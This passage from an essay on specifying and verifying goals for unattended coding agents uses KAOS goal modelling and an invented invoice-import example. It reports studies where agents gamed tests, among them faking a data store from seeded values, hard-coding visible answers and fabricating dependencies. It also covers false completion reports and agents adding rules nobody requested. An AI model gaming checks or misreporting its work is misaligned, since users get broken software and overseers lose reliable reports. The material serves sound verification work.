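Engineers can also search for a counterexample, a sequence of events in which every subgoal and domain property holds but the parent goal fails. A tool called FAUST does this with a solver that looks for ways to make a logical formula true. On the incomplete train refinement, it found the sequence in which the train goes back a block. FAUST searches only sequences up to a chosen length, so it can't rule out longer counterexamples. A user can do this informally by asking a colleague or another model to describe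 a case in which the agent satisfies every clause of its goal but the user is still unhappy with the result.

### How the invoice import meets its goal and finishes at 7:01

There is such a story for the invented invoice goal. Suppose the agent satisfies every clause and cuts the staging import to 4 minutes, a minute less than the limit. If import time grows in proportion to the number of rows, the production import takes

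4 × 200,000 / 50,000 = 16 minutes.

The import starts at 6:45 and ends at 7:01, so the finance staff don't have their invoices at 7:00. To process the production file in 15 minutes, the import must process the staging file in 3 minutes 45 seconds. The draft's limit of 5 minutes was too long, even if the import starts without delay and the invoices appear as soon as it ends.

Proportional growth is itself an assumption. If one of the 4 minutes was fixed set-up, the production import would take 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 minutes and finish at 6:58. If the import compared every row with every other row, four times as many rows would take about 16 times as long, and it would finish at 7:49. All three cases fit the 4-minute measurement, so the user can't learn from it alone whether the invoices will be on time.

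Van Lamsweerde describes a pattern for stand-ins of this kind. For example, train doors must stay closed while the train is moving, but the controller receives only the measured speed. The refinement therefore needs an accuracy subgoal, which requires the measured speed to reflect the real one. In the invoice draft, the staging time stands in for the production time, but no clause requires the two to correspond.

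A fuller refinement of the invented parent goal could divide the quarter of an hour like this:

| Subgoal | Who or what must achieve it | In the agent's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| The complete file arrives by 6:45 | The bank | No |
| The import starts by 6:46 | The program that launches it | No |
| The import processes 200,000 rows within 12 minutes, finishing by 6:58 | The import code | Only for 50,000 rows, and with too generous a limit |
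| Every invoice is correct | The import code | Only as far as the existing tests check it |
| The finance screens show the invoices within 2 minutes, by 7:00 | The display software | No |

Because the agent may change only src/import, it can take responsibility only for the import's speed and the invoices' correctness. The rest, including the start time, are assumptions. The user could let the agent change the launching program too, which would make the start time a requirement, but the agent could then break that program as well.

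The user can now ask for a better draft. In the invented case, it might read:

> A 200,000-row file imports in at most 12 minutes, every invoice is correct, all tests in tests/import pass, and nothing outside src/import changes. This goal assumes that the complete file arrives by 6:45, the import starts within 1 minute, and the screens show new invoices within 2 minutes after it finishes. The purpose is for the finance staff to have correct invoices on screen at 7:00.

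The agent can't make the bank deliver on time, but the user can now see that assumption and ask the bank about it. Obstacle analysis covers what happens if the bank is late. Because the written goal states the purpose, an agent in a fresh session that never saw the interview also has a reason to question a measurement on the smaller file.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

The invoice draft has both kinds of defect that *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. A *requirement gap* is a difference between what the people concerned want and the requirements someone has recorded. A *model gap* is a difference between the real environment and the evaluation's assumptions about it, such as its workloads, timing and hardware. "Model" here refers to those assumptions, not to a language model.

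In their main example, they asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark generated its values predictably from a starting number, or seed, so the agent's program kept the seed and regenerated each value when a test requested it. The requirement gap was the lack of a written rule that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. The model gap was that the test values were predictable, whereas real clients can send anything.

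Closing the requirement gap doesn't close the model gap, or vice versa. In the invented invoice example, the requirement gap is that the draft leaves out the deadline and the display step and says too little about correctness. The model gap is that the test uses 50,000 rows to represent 200,000. If the user added "invoices on screen by 7:00" but the agent still tested with the staging file, the test would show invoices ready at 6:49, but only for 50,000 rows. If the agent tested with 200,000 rows but the draft said nothing more about correctness, the import could be fast enough and still produce wrong invoices that the existing tests don't catch.

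Krentsel and colleagues list four sources of a requirement gap: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. The invoice draft is ambiguous as well as incomplete, because "Imports in under 5 minutes" could mean the time the program runs or the time from when the file arrives to when the invoices appear. Krentsel and colleagues recommend looking for cases where plausible readings require different behaviour, then asking the people concerned which they want. Here the agent could ask whether an import that runs for 4 minutes but shows its invoices 3 minutes later meets the limit.

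A *false acceptance* occurs when the evaluator accepts a program that would violate what people want under at least one relevant real condition. The 4-minute import is an example, because it would pass the evaluator but produce the invoices late with 200,000 rows. A false acceptance doesn't always cause visible harm immediately. At 12,500 rows a minute, the import could process 187,500 rows by 7:00, so on a morning with a smaller file than that, the staff would have their invoices on time and nobody would notice the defect.

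Krentsel and colleagues distinguish this from an evaluation gap, in which the evaluator misses a violation of the recorded requirements under the assumed conditions. A sound formal proof can close an evaluation gap, but not a requirement gap or a model gap.

Agents can also widen the gaps by inventing requirements. In one of Krentsel and colleagues' examples, an agent acts as though the key-value store must delete entries older than thirty days, which nobody asked for. If the agent writes such a rule into its goal, the user can catch it by asking which purpose it serves. The user can't catch it this way if the agent follows the rule without writing it down.

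Krentsel and colleagues argue that no review of the text can certify that both gaps are closed for a system in a changing world. People know some of what they want only when they see a result they dislike, and a fuller description of the environment may still leave something out. Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for tightly bounded tasks. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, engineers can state the required output for every possible input, though that statement doesn't cover power use or heat. The invoice import depends on a bank, a launching program and other people's screens, so a good refinement can narrow its gaps but can't prove that none remain.

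### An independent goal model from the interview

The agent that drafted the goal is likely to miss what it left out, and another model may do little better if it reads only the draft. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who share the same requirements, assumptions and context judge the work from the same premises, so adding reviewers doesn't add evidence about what people want. The interview transcript can provide some of that evidence, because it contains the user's own words, including any that the drafting agent dropped.

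The user can therefore give the transcript to a second model in a fresh session and withhold the written goal. The second model lists every goal it finds and quotes the words that support each one. It arranges the goals into a tree, with purposes above the means of achieving them, and marks any purpose it inferred without a supporting quote. The user or a program then compares the tree with the written goal. If a goal in the tree has no counterpart in the written goal, the agent may have omitted it. If a clause in the written goal doesn't match anything in the transcript, the agent may have added it. If the clauses would not be enough to achieve a purpose in the tree, the written goal is incomplete.

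In the invented invoice example, the seven o'clock deadline never came up in the interview, so the second model can't recover it from the transcript. If the user had mentioned the deadline even in passing, the model could have added it to its tree. The model can still flag that "make the import faster" has no purpose above it in the tree, which suggests that the agent never asked why the user wanted it.

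The second model might instead fill the blank with a plausible guess, such as lower server costs. If that guess went into the goal without being labeled as one, the check would widen the requirement gap. So the second model should turn every purpose it infers into a question for the user.

### How accurately language models extract goals

In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) tested most of the steps in building such a tree. They collected 34 transcripts in which students interviewed one another about web applications, from email to flight booking. After each interview, the interviewer wrote down the goals the other student had described. GPT-4o then extracted goals from the same transcripts, reading four speaker turns at a time in overlapping windows. The researchers ran the extraction ten times because the model's answers varied, then grouped similar goals and kept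 one from each group.

GPT-4o's goals matched 173 (69 percent) of the 249 goals the interviewers listed. GPT-4o also found 30 goals that the interviewers hadn't listed. Sharfuddin and Breaux give the match rate as 62 percent because they include those 30 in the total. The interviewers' lists were an imperfect standard, since most interviewers were probably beginners and they sometimes added goals from their own knowledge. One listed searching for songs by title, although the student had described searching by mood or keyword.

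GPT-4o was much better at pointing to evidence for the goals it found. Sharfuddin and Breaux checked its links to the transcript by hand and judged 98.7 percent of them correct. In one of the two errors, a student had described being unable to save and read posts offline, and GPT-4o listed saving and reading posts offline as a goal. A user can therefore check a proposed omission by reading the quoted words, so a false alarm takes little time to dismiss. The goals that the model misses are a bigger problem, because the user has no quotation to check.

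GPT-4o was less reliable at arranging goals into a tree. It generated goal models for 15 of the transcripts, and the researchers judged a sample of 550 pairs of goals. GPT-4o was right about whether one goal refined the other in 72.2 percent of the pairs, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Most of its false links joined goals that complemented each other, such as booking flights early and making sure the flight times suit a work schedule. People find this hard too. The two researchers' agreement was initially only 0.288 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.711 after they wrote rules for the difficult cases.

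Sharfuddin and Breaux tested whether GPT-4o could identify when one goal helps to satisfy another. They excluded AND-refinements, so they did not test whether it could identify when a set of subgoals is sufficient. The invoice example requires this second ability. A model could link a faster import to invoices by 7:00 and still miss that the production file is four times as large.

Another test used project descriptions instead of interviews. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Goal Extraction in Requirements Engineering*, Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 identify the people who would use a system, then their broad goals, and then the specific goals below those. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each answer out of 10 and sent back criticism if the score was below 8.5, for up to three rounds. The researchers compared the results with hand-made lists containing 82 specific goals across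 four projects, including a hospital management system and the London Ambulance Service.

The best scores (harmonic means of precision and recall) were 0.76 for users, 0.62 for broad goals and 0.61 for specific goals. For specific goals, precision was 0.78 and recall was 0.51, so the models omitted far more than they invented. These figures include partial credit for similar meaning, so a recall of 0.51 doesn't mean the models found exactly half the goals.

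Arnaudo and colleagues also ran GPT-4 without the critic, using otherwise identical prompts. Recall on the specific goals fell from 0.51 to 0.38, while precision barely changed. A second model therefore seems to help mainly by recovering omitted goals, which is what a user wants from an independent check. However, this critic read GPT-4's answers before responding, so the experiment didn't test how well a model would do if it built its own tree first. Arnaudo and colleagues also left out quality goals, such as speed, to keep the hand-made lists manageable. A deadline for invoices could easily count as a quality goal.

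GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old by late 2026 standards, and current models probably miss less, but splitting the transcript may still be worthwhile. When Sharfuddin and Breaux gave GPT-4o a whole transcript at once, it extracted more goals from the first third and the fewest from the last tenth. About 16 percent of the phrases it quoted didn't match the transcript, compared with 6 percent when it was given short overlapping windows. A user who wants a second model to check a long interview can split the transcript the same way and run the extraction several times. Any well-supported goal missing from the draft is then worth asking about, but finding none is only weak evidence that the draft is complete.

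## Choosing what will count as proof that the goal is met

The improved invoice draft requires a 200,000-row file to import in at most 12 minutes and every invoice to be correct. Both requirements have to be checked at the end of the run. The agent can easily time an import, but it has no direct way to tell whether an invoice is correct, so it will rely on a stand-in, most likely the tests already in the repository.

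### What an agent can observe and control

A rule in KAOS explains why the agent needs a stand-in. *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) describes every agent, in the broad KAOS sense, by the variables it monitors and those it controls. Analysts may assign a goal to an agent only if the agent can achieve it using those variables.

One of their examples is a plane that should switch on reverse thrust, which slows it after landing, when it is moving on the runway:

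MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

The symbol ○ means "in the next state". The autopilot can't be responsible for this goal because it can't observe whether the plane is moving on the runway. Analysts therefore replace that condition with "the wheels are turning", and then with "the wheel sensor is sending pulses", which the autopilot does receive. The autopilot can meet the new goal, but doing so serves the original purpose only if two things are true. The sensor must send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, which is an accuracy goal like the one that linked a train's measured speed to its real speed. The wheels must also turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway, which is an assumption about the environment. On a wet runway the plane can aquaplane, moving while its wheels stand still, and the autopilot then leaves reverse thrust off while still meeting the new goal.

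A coding agent is in much the same position as the autopilot. It can read files and command output and change code, but it can't see the finance staff's screens. It therefore can't verify that "staff see correct invoices", though it can verify that "all tests in tests/import pass". In KAOS, replacing the first goal with the second is good practice, provided somebody also writes down the accuracy goal that links them. In the invented invoice example, that goal would be that the tests pass if and only if the invoices are correct. The agent's draft included the tests but not the accuracy goal.

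Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is beyond an agent exactly when at least one of five conditions holds. All five can arise in the invented case:

| Why the agent can't be responsible for the goal | Invented example |
|---|---|
| It can't monitor something the goal refers to | The agent can't see the finance screens |
| It can't control something the goal constrains | The agent may not change the program that starts the import |
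| The goal depends on future events | The code must be fast enough tonight for files the bank has yet to send |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | The bank sends no file |
| The goal has no time limit, so the agent can postpone it forever without violating it | The staff "eventually" get their invoices |

In almost every unattended run, the agent finishes before the events the user cares about. Its evidence therefore comes from a rehearsal, which has to resemble those events.

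Letier and van Lamsweerde also say that an agent must be able to meet a goal without restricting its behaviour more than the goal requires. Suppose a controller must keep a mine pump on whenever the water is high, but can't observe the water level. It could satisfy the goal by never switching the pump off, but they don't accept this solution. Similarly, an import that can't tell right invoices from wrong ones could meet the goal "show no wrong invoices" by showing none.

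An accuracy goal also needs someone responsible for it. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's ambulance example, the dispatch software can't observe an accident, so it works from a form, and the assistant who takes the call is responsible for recording the true location on it. In the invented invoice case, the coding agent is a poor candidate for this role because it would need another source to know which invoices are right. A member of the finance staff could compare a sample with the bank's transactions. The old import is slow, but if its invoices have been correct, the agent can also run both versions on the same file and compare the results.

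### How Claude Code and Codex decide that a run is finished

After each turn in Claude Code, the evaluator receives the goal and the conversation so far. It returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude continues, using the reason as guidance. If it is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records success. If the evaluator judges that the condition cannot be met, Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure.

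The evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write a condition that "Claude's own output can demonstrate", and to state how Claude should prove it, for example by showing that a test command exits without an error. In KAOS terms, the evaluator monitors only the transcript. This adds another accuracy goal to the chain, because the transcript must correctly show what happened in the project. The transcript is fairly strong evidence when Claude runs the tests and their raw output appears in it. It is weaker evidence when Claude only summarises a result, or edits the code again after the tests have passed.

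Codex has no separate evaluator, so the model that does the work also ends the run, by calling a tool with the status "complete" or "blocked". If a turn ends while the goal is still active, Codex starts another turn with a hidden message. 60ke reproduces the message's template from the source code. The template requires the model to treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the goal and check them against the current state of the project. The audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". The model also mustn't redefine success around what it has already built, and it may report being blocked only after the same obstacle has persisted for three consecutive turns.

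*Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the audit as a checklist that pairs each requirement with evidence. Passing tests are not enough if the goal includes requirements that the tests don't cover. Running out of tokens doesn't count as success either. *Codex Source Dive (II)* (luna-shi) points out that Codex gives that outcome its own status. OpenAI tells users, more loosely, that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition".

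Codex's audit can draw on more evidence than Claude Code's evaluator, because the model can open a file or rerun a command before it decides, though neither can look at a finance screen. In Codex, the model doing the audit also did the work, so it still has the assumptions it worked from. Claude Code's evaluator doesn't start with those assumptions, but it sees only what the worker shows it.

Codex derives its checklist from the written goal, so the goal's wording also affects what Codex checks. In the invented example, the original draft required only that the tests pass, so even a perfect audit would check nothing else. The improved draft includes the clause "every invoice is correct", which gives Codex a reason to look for evidence beyond the tests.

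Users can adjust some of this. In Claude Code, they can set a Stop hook, an action that runs whenever a turn ends, to execute a script instead of prompting a model. The script measures the project directly, so its result doesn't depend on how Claude reports the work. OpenHands, another coding agent, has a goal function that lets users choose one model to do the work and a second to judge it, though its sample code uses GPT-5.5 for both. Using a second copy of the same model as the judge helps because that copy didn't do the work, but it may well misread an ambiguous goal in the same way.

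### When one model writes the goal, does the work and supplies the evidence

In the invented invoice example, the goal, the code and the timing could all be based on the agent's belief that the staging file is typical of the real one. They would then be consistent with each other, but the user would learn nothing new from that.

Several checks protect the user far less when they all rest on the same belief. Suppose a misreading has a one in ten chance of getting past any single check. It would get past three independent checks one time in a thousand. If all three rest on the same belief, they succeed or fail together, so the misreading still gets through one time in ten.

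Tests that an agent writes for its own code are the most common case of this. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents recreated established programs from their manuals, without access to the originals. One was make, a tool that compiles software from many source files. All the agents' tests passed, but their version could at first build little more than a simple C program. When the researchers tried it on real software, they found many missing features, and adding them took about another week. The agents had derived the tests and the code from the same specification, so anything they overlooked was missing from both.

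Agents also tend not to recheck their earlier work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages, each agent extending its own earlier code. The agents could run any checks they liked but received no results from the hidden tests. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed 83.6 percent of first stages but completed only 49.3 percent of whole features. The agents rarely broke code that had worked. They mostly built on faults that were already there, and their own tests seldom covered the earlier stages.

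The form of agents' tests doesn't seem to be the main problem. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared small samples of test files from open-source projects and found that assertions, the lines that state what a result should be, were nearly as strong in agents' tests as in human ones. But 11.58 percent of the agents' assertions followed patterns that the analysis didn't recognise, compared with 1.46 percent of the human ones, and a reviewer has to work out what such a line does. A strong assertion can also state the wrong expected value. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that this can lead the agent to "repair" code in the wrong direction.

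Developers who work with agents every day still ask them to write their own tests. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) says that the tests usually aren't great, but that writing them almost always leads the model to find problems in its work. Self-written tests are useful for finding bugs but much weaker as proof that the user will be satisfied.

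The remedy is to take at least part of the standard from another source. Trail of Bits refers to a threat model in almost every goal, because that file defines what counts as a valid bug without prescribing how to find one. If engineers wrote or checked the file beforehand, the standard doesn't come from the model whose work will be judged against it.

### Measuring a check by what it accepts and rejects

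A user can test the completion check before the run. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes two measures for specifications. A specification here is anything a program can check, from a single test to a full logical contract. It is *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects wrong behaviour. This sense of "complete" differs from the one used for goal refinements, where it meant that the subgoals were enough to achieve their parent.

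To calculate both, the user needs a set of examples T, each consisting of an input i and a correct output o. The specification is sound with respect to T if it accepts every pair (i, o). For completeness, someone replaces the correct outputs with altered ones and counts how many the specification rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

Both measures can be calculated before any code is finished. They require only some right answers, which a user can supply by approving a few examples, and some plausible wrong ones.

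Lahiri's main illustration is a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires that every element of the result be in both lists and that no element appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification strong. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3], which the specification accepts, so it is sound on this example. It rejects [2, 3, 5] because 5 isn't in both lists, and [2, 2, 3] because 2 appears twice. But it accepts [2]. It also accepts the empty list, which has no elements that could break either requirement, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification for any two lists.

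With those four wrong results, the specification's completeness is 2/4, or 0.5. The fault is in the first clause, which states that *if* an element is in the result, it is in both lists. It should use "if and only if", so that every shared element must also appear in the result. The corrected specification rejects all four wrong results and scores 1. In the full evaluation that this example comes from, automated measurements exposed three mislabelled specifications and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies, all of which human labelling had missed.

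The same exercise works for the hypothetical invoice import. Suppose the user has a second model make 20 deliberately altered copies of a correct set of invoices, then runs the existing check on each copy. The check rejects 13, so its completeness is 13/20 = 0.65.

The seven sets it accepts are more useful than the score. For example, the 13 rejected sets might contain wrong amounts or dates, while four of the accepted sets lack some invoices and three have invoices addressed to the wrong customer. A faster import that processed rows in batches and lost the last batch would then pass. The user could add a test that compares the number of invoices with the number the file should produce. If it caught the four incomplete sets, completeness would rise to 17/20, or 0.85.

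A score of 0.65 doesn't mean the check will catch 65 percent of real errors. If all 20 alterations had been wrong amounts, this check would have scored 1 and still missed lost invoices. Lahiri wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make, which are harder to produce than random changes. The user also has to vary everything that matters. None of these 20 altered sets arrives late, so the score doesn't show whether the check would catch a missed seven o'clock deadline.

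An unsound check can reject correct work. Suppose a test required the invoices to be in the order the old import wrote them, though nobody in finance cares about the order. A faster version that handled several batches at once might produce every invoice correctly and still fail. An unattended agent could then spend half the night restoring the old order, and perhaps lose most of the gain in speed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls rejecting a correct solution a false negative and accepting a wrong one a false positive.

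A user who has no time to make 20 alterations can use a quicker test of completeness. One of the developers in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* advises that a test should fail if someone reverts the change it is meant to check. In the invented case, the timing check should fail on the old import. The correctness tests should pass on both versions, because the old import's fault is that it is slow. A timing check that passes before the agent has done anything is measuring the wrong thing.

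### Passing the visible cases and failing the rest

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent's success on visible checks carries over to the rest of what the user asked for. In 25 tasks, coding agents had to build, extend or improve other AI agents for work ranging from translating scientific PDFs to proving theorems. In the build and extend tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and could submit versions of its work to see how they scored on those cases. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six hidden cases that tested the same requirement, including clauses the examples left out.

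Eleven of the runs that built an agent from scratch finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of them had the answers to its two visible cases written directly into the code. In one task that extended an existing product, the result scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the hidden ones. Overall, the best coding agents averaged 19.1 at building agents and 31.6 at extending them.

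The improvement tasks are a cleaner comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. Average scores rose by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On one benchmark, two DeepSeek models had their agents recognise the visible task types by keyword and follow a prepared routine for each. This raised the visible scores by 8.1 and 59.4 points and lowered both hidden scores by about 15.

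Many deliveries didn't work at all. Of 270 hidden-case runs by newly built agents, 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly always by crashing or timing out. These failures were hard to see in the code. Leaving aside the weakest model, a model that reviewed the source code gave the deliveries that scored zero an average of 44.2 and the others 45.8. One extended agent passed every validity check but left four of its five required types of output empty in every hidden case, then declared its run complete. Lahiri's empty list would have passed a weak specification in the same way.

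Wang and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. In the building and improvement tasks, the records contradicted 9 of 61 reports. All nine had claimed completion, and the records didn't contradict any report that admitted partial failure. An evaluator that reads the whole conversation might catch some of these false claims, since some of the evidence against them was in the agents' own records.

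Some gap between visible and hidden scores was inevitable, because the tasks are hard and two examples can't cover a long requirement. Building a new AI agent is also a bigger job than speeding up an import. Scores vary a lot between attempts too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on three attempts at the same task. But the obvious remedies helped less than one would hope. Going from no visible cases to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points on both tasks tested, while going from two to four raised neither score and halved one. With instructions to write extra cases and run the finished product from end to end, the agents' average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task, which was within the normal variation, and barely changed on the other. Even with more time for each case, visible scores averaged 70.3 and hidden scores 31.5.

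More complete visible tests leave a gap too. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately and the hidden ones combined them. For a database, for instance, the visible tests would check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test would do both in a single query. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

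Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer runs didn't reliably close the gap. When the agent kept refining a single version, a strategy that closely resembles a /goal run, the typical gap grew as the run went on.

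Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. Some of it was exploitation: one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. But a gap also arises when an agent builds two features in good faith and doesn't notice that they clash. *The Verification Horizon* reserves "reward hacking" for an agent that exploits something, such as a leaked solution, and attributes other false positives to inadequate tests. The user gets faulty software in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better tests are the remedy for an honest oversight, while an agent that looks for shortcuts also needs limits on what it can read and change.

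Telling agents not to take shortcuts may not be enough to stop them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get existing software running when a component it depended on was missing. In some cases, the tests passed only because the agent had written a replacement for the missing component. Instructions not to do this made it less common but didn't prevent it.

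### Choosing between commands, hidden tests, model judges and people

The four main kinds of check fail in different ways, so a user can cover much of one's weakness with another.

| Check | Good at | Likely to miss | Use in the invented invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command the agent can run | Repeating an exact measurement after every change | Anything nobody thought to measure | Time the import of a 200,000-row file |
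| A test the agent can't see | Revealing code that fits only the visible cases | Requirements missing from the hidden cases too | Import another day's file |
| A model judge | Assessing qualities that are hard to measure | Anything outside the material it receives | Check that each clause of the goal has evidence |
| A person looking at the result | Comparing the result with what people wanted | Rare errors in a large output | Look at invoices on a finance screen |

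Most of the proof should come from commands, because they take little enough compute to run all night and their results don't depend on anyone's judgement. A user who expects the agent to need many attempts should spend time on these first, and measure how complete they are by altering outputs and checking how many of the changes the commands catch.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) presents a method for building agents from written descriptions of their behaviour, and the method hides 30 to 60 percent of its tests. The hidden tests include boundary cases, such as an order exactly at the limit for a refund, and tests in which a known change to the input must cause a matching change in the output. In the invented case, doubling one transaction should double the amount on the corresponding invoice, and a user can check that without knowing the right answer for every row. A hidden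 test stops being hidden once its result goes back to the agent. When a hidden test fails in production, TDAD moves it into the visible set and rebuilds the agent, so the user needs new hidden tests. In Claude Code, the evaluator's reasons become guidance for the next turn, so the user should run hidden tests after the run rather than inside the loop.

The quality of a model judge's verdict depends heavily on what the model is shown. In AgentSWE, a model that read only the source code couldn't separate the worthless deliveries from the rest, though running most of them once would have exposed the problem. For the hidden cases, the researchers first rejected anything that crashed or timed out, then gave a judge the outputs, a record of the execution and a detailed scoring guide. A user can follow the same order, using commands to check whatever they can before asking a model for a verdict.

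People are the only ones who can confirm that the result is what they wanted, but they can't read 200,000 rows. If 1 percent of the invoices were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one wrong invoice with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

A person looking at 20 invoices will probably notice if every date is in the wrong format, but will probably miss a fault that affects one customer in a hundred. A sample of 300 would raise the chance of including an affected invoice to about 95 percent. The comparison with the old import is much better for finding these rarer faults, because a program can compare every invoice.

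For the invented import, a reasonable completion check would therefore have the agent time the import of a 200,000-row file, run the existing tests, and compare every invoice with the old import's output for the same file. The comparison script should be outside src/import, because the goal already forbids the agent from changing anything outside that directory. After the run, the user could repeat the timing and the comparison with a file from another day that the agent never had. If the old import had been making a mistake, the new one would reproduce it and pass, so somebody in finance should still compare a sample of invoices with the bank's records.

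That leaves the screens, which should show new invoices within 2 minutes after the import ends. The agent can't see the screens from the repository, so it should report that clause as unverified instead of counting the goal as met. Someone in finance can check it the next morning by watching a screen from 6:58.

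## Finding conditions that would defeat the goal

Under the improved invoice draft, the finance staff can count on having their invoices at 7:00 only if the assumptions about the bank, the launching program and the screens hold that morning. Obstacle analysis is the KAOS technique for finding, while a goal is still easy to change, the conditions that would make it fail.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed the technique because first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. For example, a scientific journal might set the goal that reviewers return every review within four weeks. This goal fails if a request gets lost or a reviewer has the wrong deadline in mind.

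### What makes a condition an obstacle

An obstacle has to defeat the goal, and it has to be possible. For a goal G, a candidate obstacle O and the domain properties Dom, van Lamsweerde and Letier require:

- Obstruction: O, Dom ⊨ ¬G
- Domain consistency: O, Dom ⊭ false

The symbol ¬ means "not". O can occur in a world with these domain properties, and whenever it does, the goal fails.

The consistency condition rules out dangers that can't occur. Suppose a device must raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. The alarm is off during start-up, so an engineer worries about low pressure while the device is both running and starting up. That would defeat the goal, but running and starting up are separate modes on this device, so it can't happen. The condition is especially useful when a language model does the searching, because a model can produce far-fetched dangers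 indefinitely and a person has to dismiss each one.

### The runway example and complete sets of obstacles

The autopilot that switches on reverse thrust relies on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. Aquaplaning is one way for that assumption to fail. To find others, van Lamsweerde and Letier list what turning wheels require: the wheels must be out, nothing may block them, and the plane must not be aquaplaning. Each requirement gives an obstacle:

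- O₁: the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are not out.
- O₂: the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are blocked.
- O₃: the plane is moving on the runway and aquaplaning.

A set of obstacles is complete if ruling out all of them guarantees the goal:

¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

Suppose, then, that a plane is moving on the runway with its wheels out and unblocked, and that it isn't aquaplaning. It doesn't follow from the facts so far that the wheels turn, even though this seems obvious, because those facts are only about what is necessary for the wheels to turn, and nobody has yet stated what is sufficient. The three obstacles form a complete set only if the engineers also know that, on a moving plane, wheels in this condition do turn.

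If the engineers don't know that, they can write the leftover case down as a fourth obstacle: the plane is moving, none of the three conditions applies, and the wheels still aren't turning. This makes the set complete, but only trivially, since "something else went wrong" would complete any list. It is more useful to ask someone who knows planes whether the leftover case can happen. The expert may say it can't, which gives the engineers the missing fact, or may describe a real obstacle, such as a landing so light that the wheels barely grip.

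Completeness therefore depends on what people know about the domain, and they can be wrong. In the invented invoice example, an agent that doesn't know about the company's nightly backup might list only a late file and a file the bank sends twice. It could then conclude that nothing else can go wrong, and its reasoning would be correct given the facts it had.

### Working backwards from a failed goal

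Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting with the most specific goals, those that a single person, device or program is responsible for. It is easier to think of ways to break "the complete file arrives by 6:45" than ways to break "the finance staff can do their work".

The analyst negates each goal and then works backwards. Many goals have the form C ⇒ ◊T, meaning that whenever C holds, T will hold at some future time. Such a goal fails if C holds at some point and T never follows:

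◊(C ∧ □¬T)

The symbol □ means "from then on, always". Next, the analyst looks for a domain property T ⇒ N, which states that T requires some condition N. If N never holds, T can't hold either, so this is a candidate obstacle:

◊(C ∧ □¬N)

For example, the goal might be that everyone who is invited to a meeting, knows about it and finds it convenient attends. The goal fails if any such person never attends. A person can attend only if the meeting takes place and still suits them on the day, so two obstacles are an indefinite postponement and a last-minute impediment. The person must also have the right date in mind, so a third obstacle is believing the wrong date. The analyst can repeat the step on any of these obstacles, for instance by asking how someone could come to believe the wrong date.

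Analysts can begin without a full set of domain properties by asking people who know the domain what T requires. Each answer gives them a new fact and a new obstacle.

An "if and only if" goal can fail in two directions. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* describes a car that should release its handbrake if and only if the driver wants to start. The car infers the driver's intention from the engine speeding up, but the engine might speed up because of the air conditioning, or the driver might want to start without the engine speeding up. The invoice example has an accuracy goal of the same form, that the tests pass if and only if the invoices are correct. The obstacles to it are wrong invoices that pass and correct invoices that fail.

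In the invented case, working backwards from three of the subgoals gives three obstacles:

- The complete file must arrive by 6:45, and the bank may send it late.
- The import must process 200,000 rows within 12 minutes, which requires the database to be free enough. A nightly backup that overruns may slow it down.
- Every invoice must be correct, which requires the import to process each transaction once. If the bank sends the same file twice, the import may invoice customers twice.

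The user then checks that each obstacle can happen. The simplest way is to describe a morning when it does. For example, the bank's system might get no confirmation that the file arrived, so it sends the file again. If someone at the bank explains that the system can't send a file twice, the user drops the obstacle and records that fact as a domain property.

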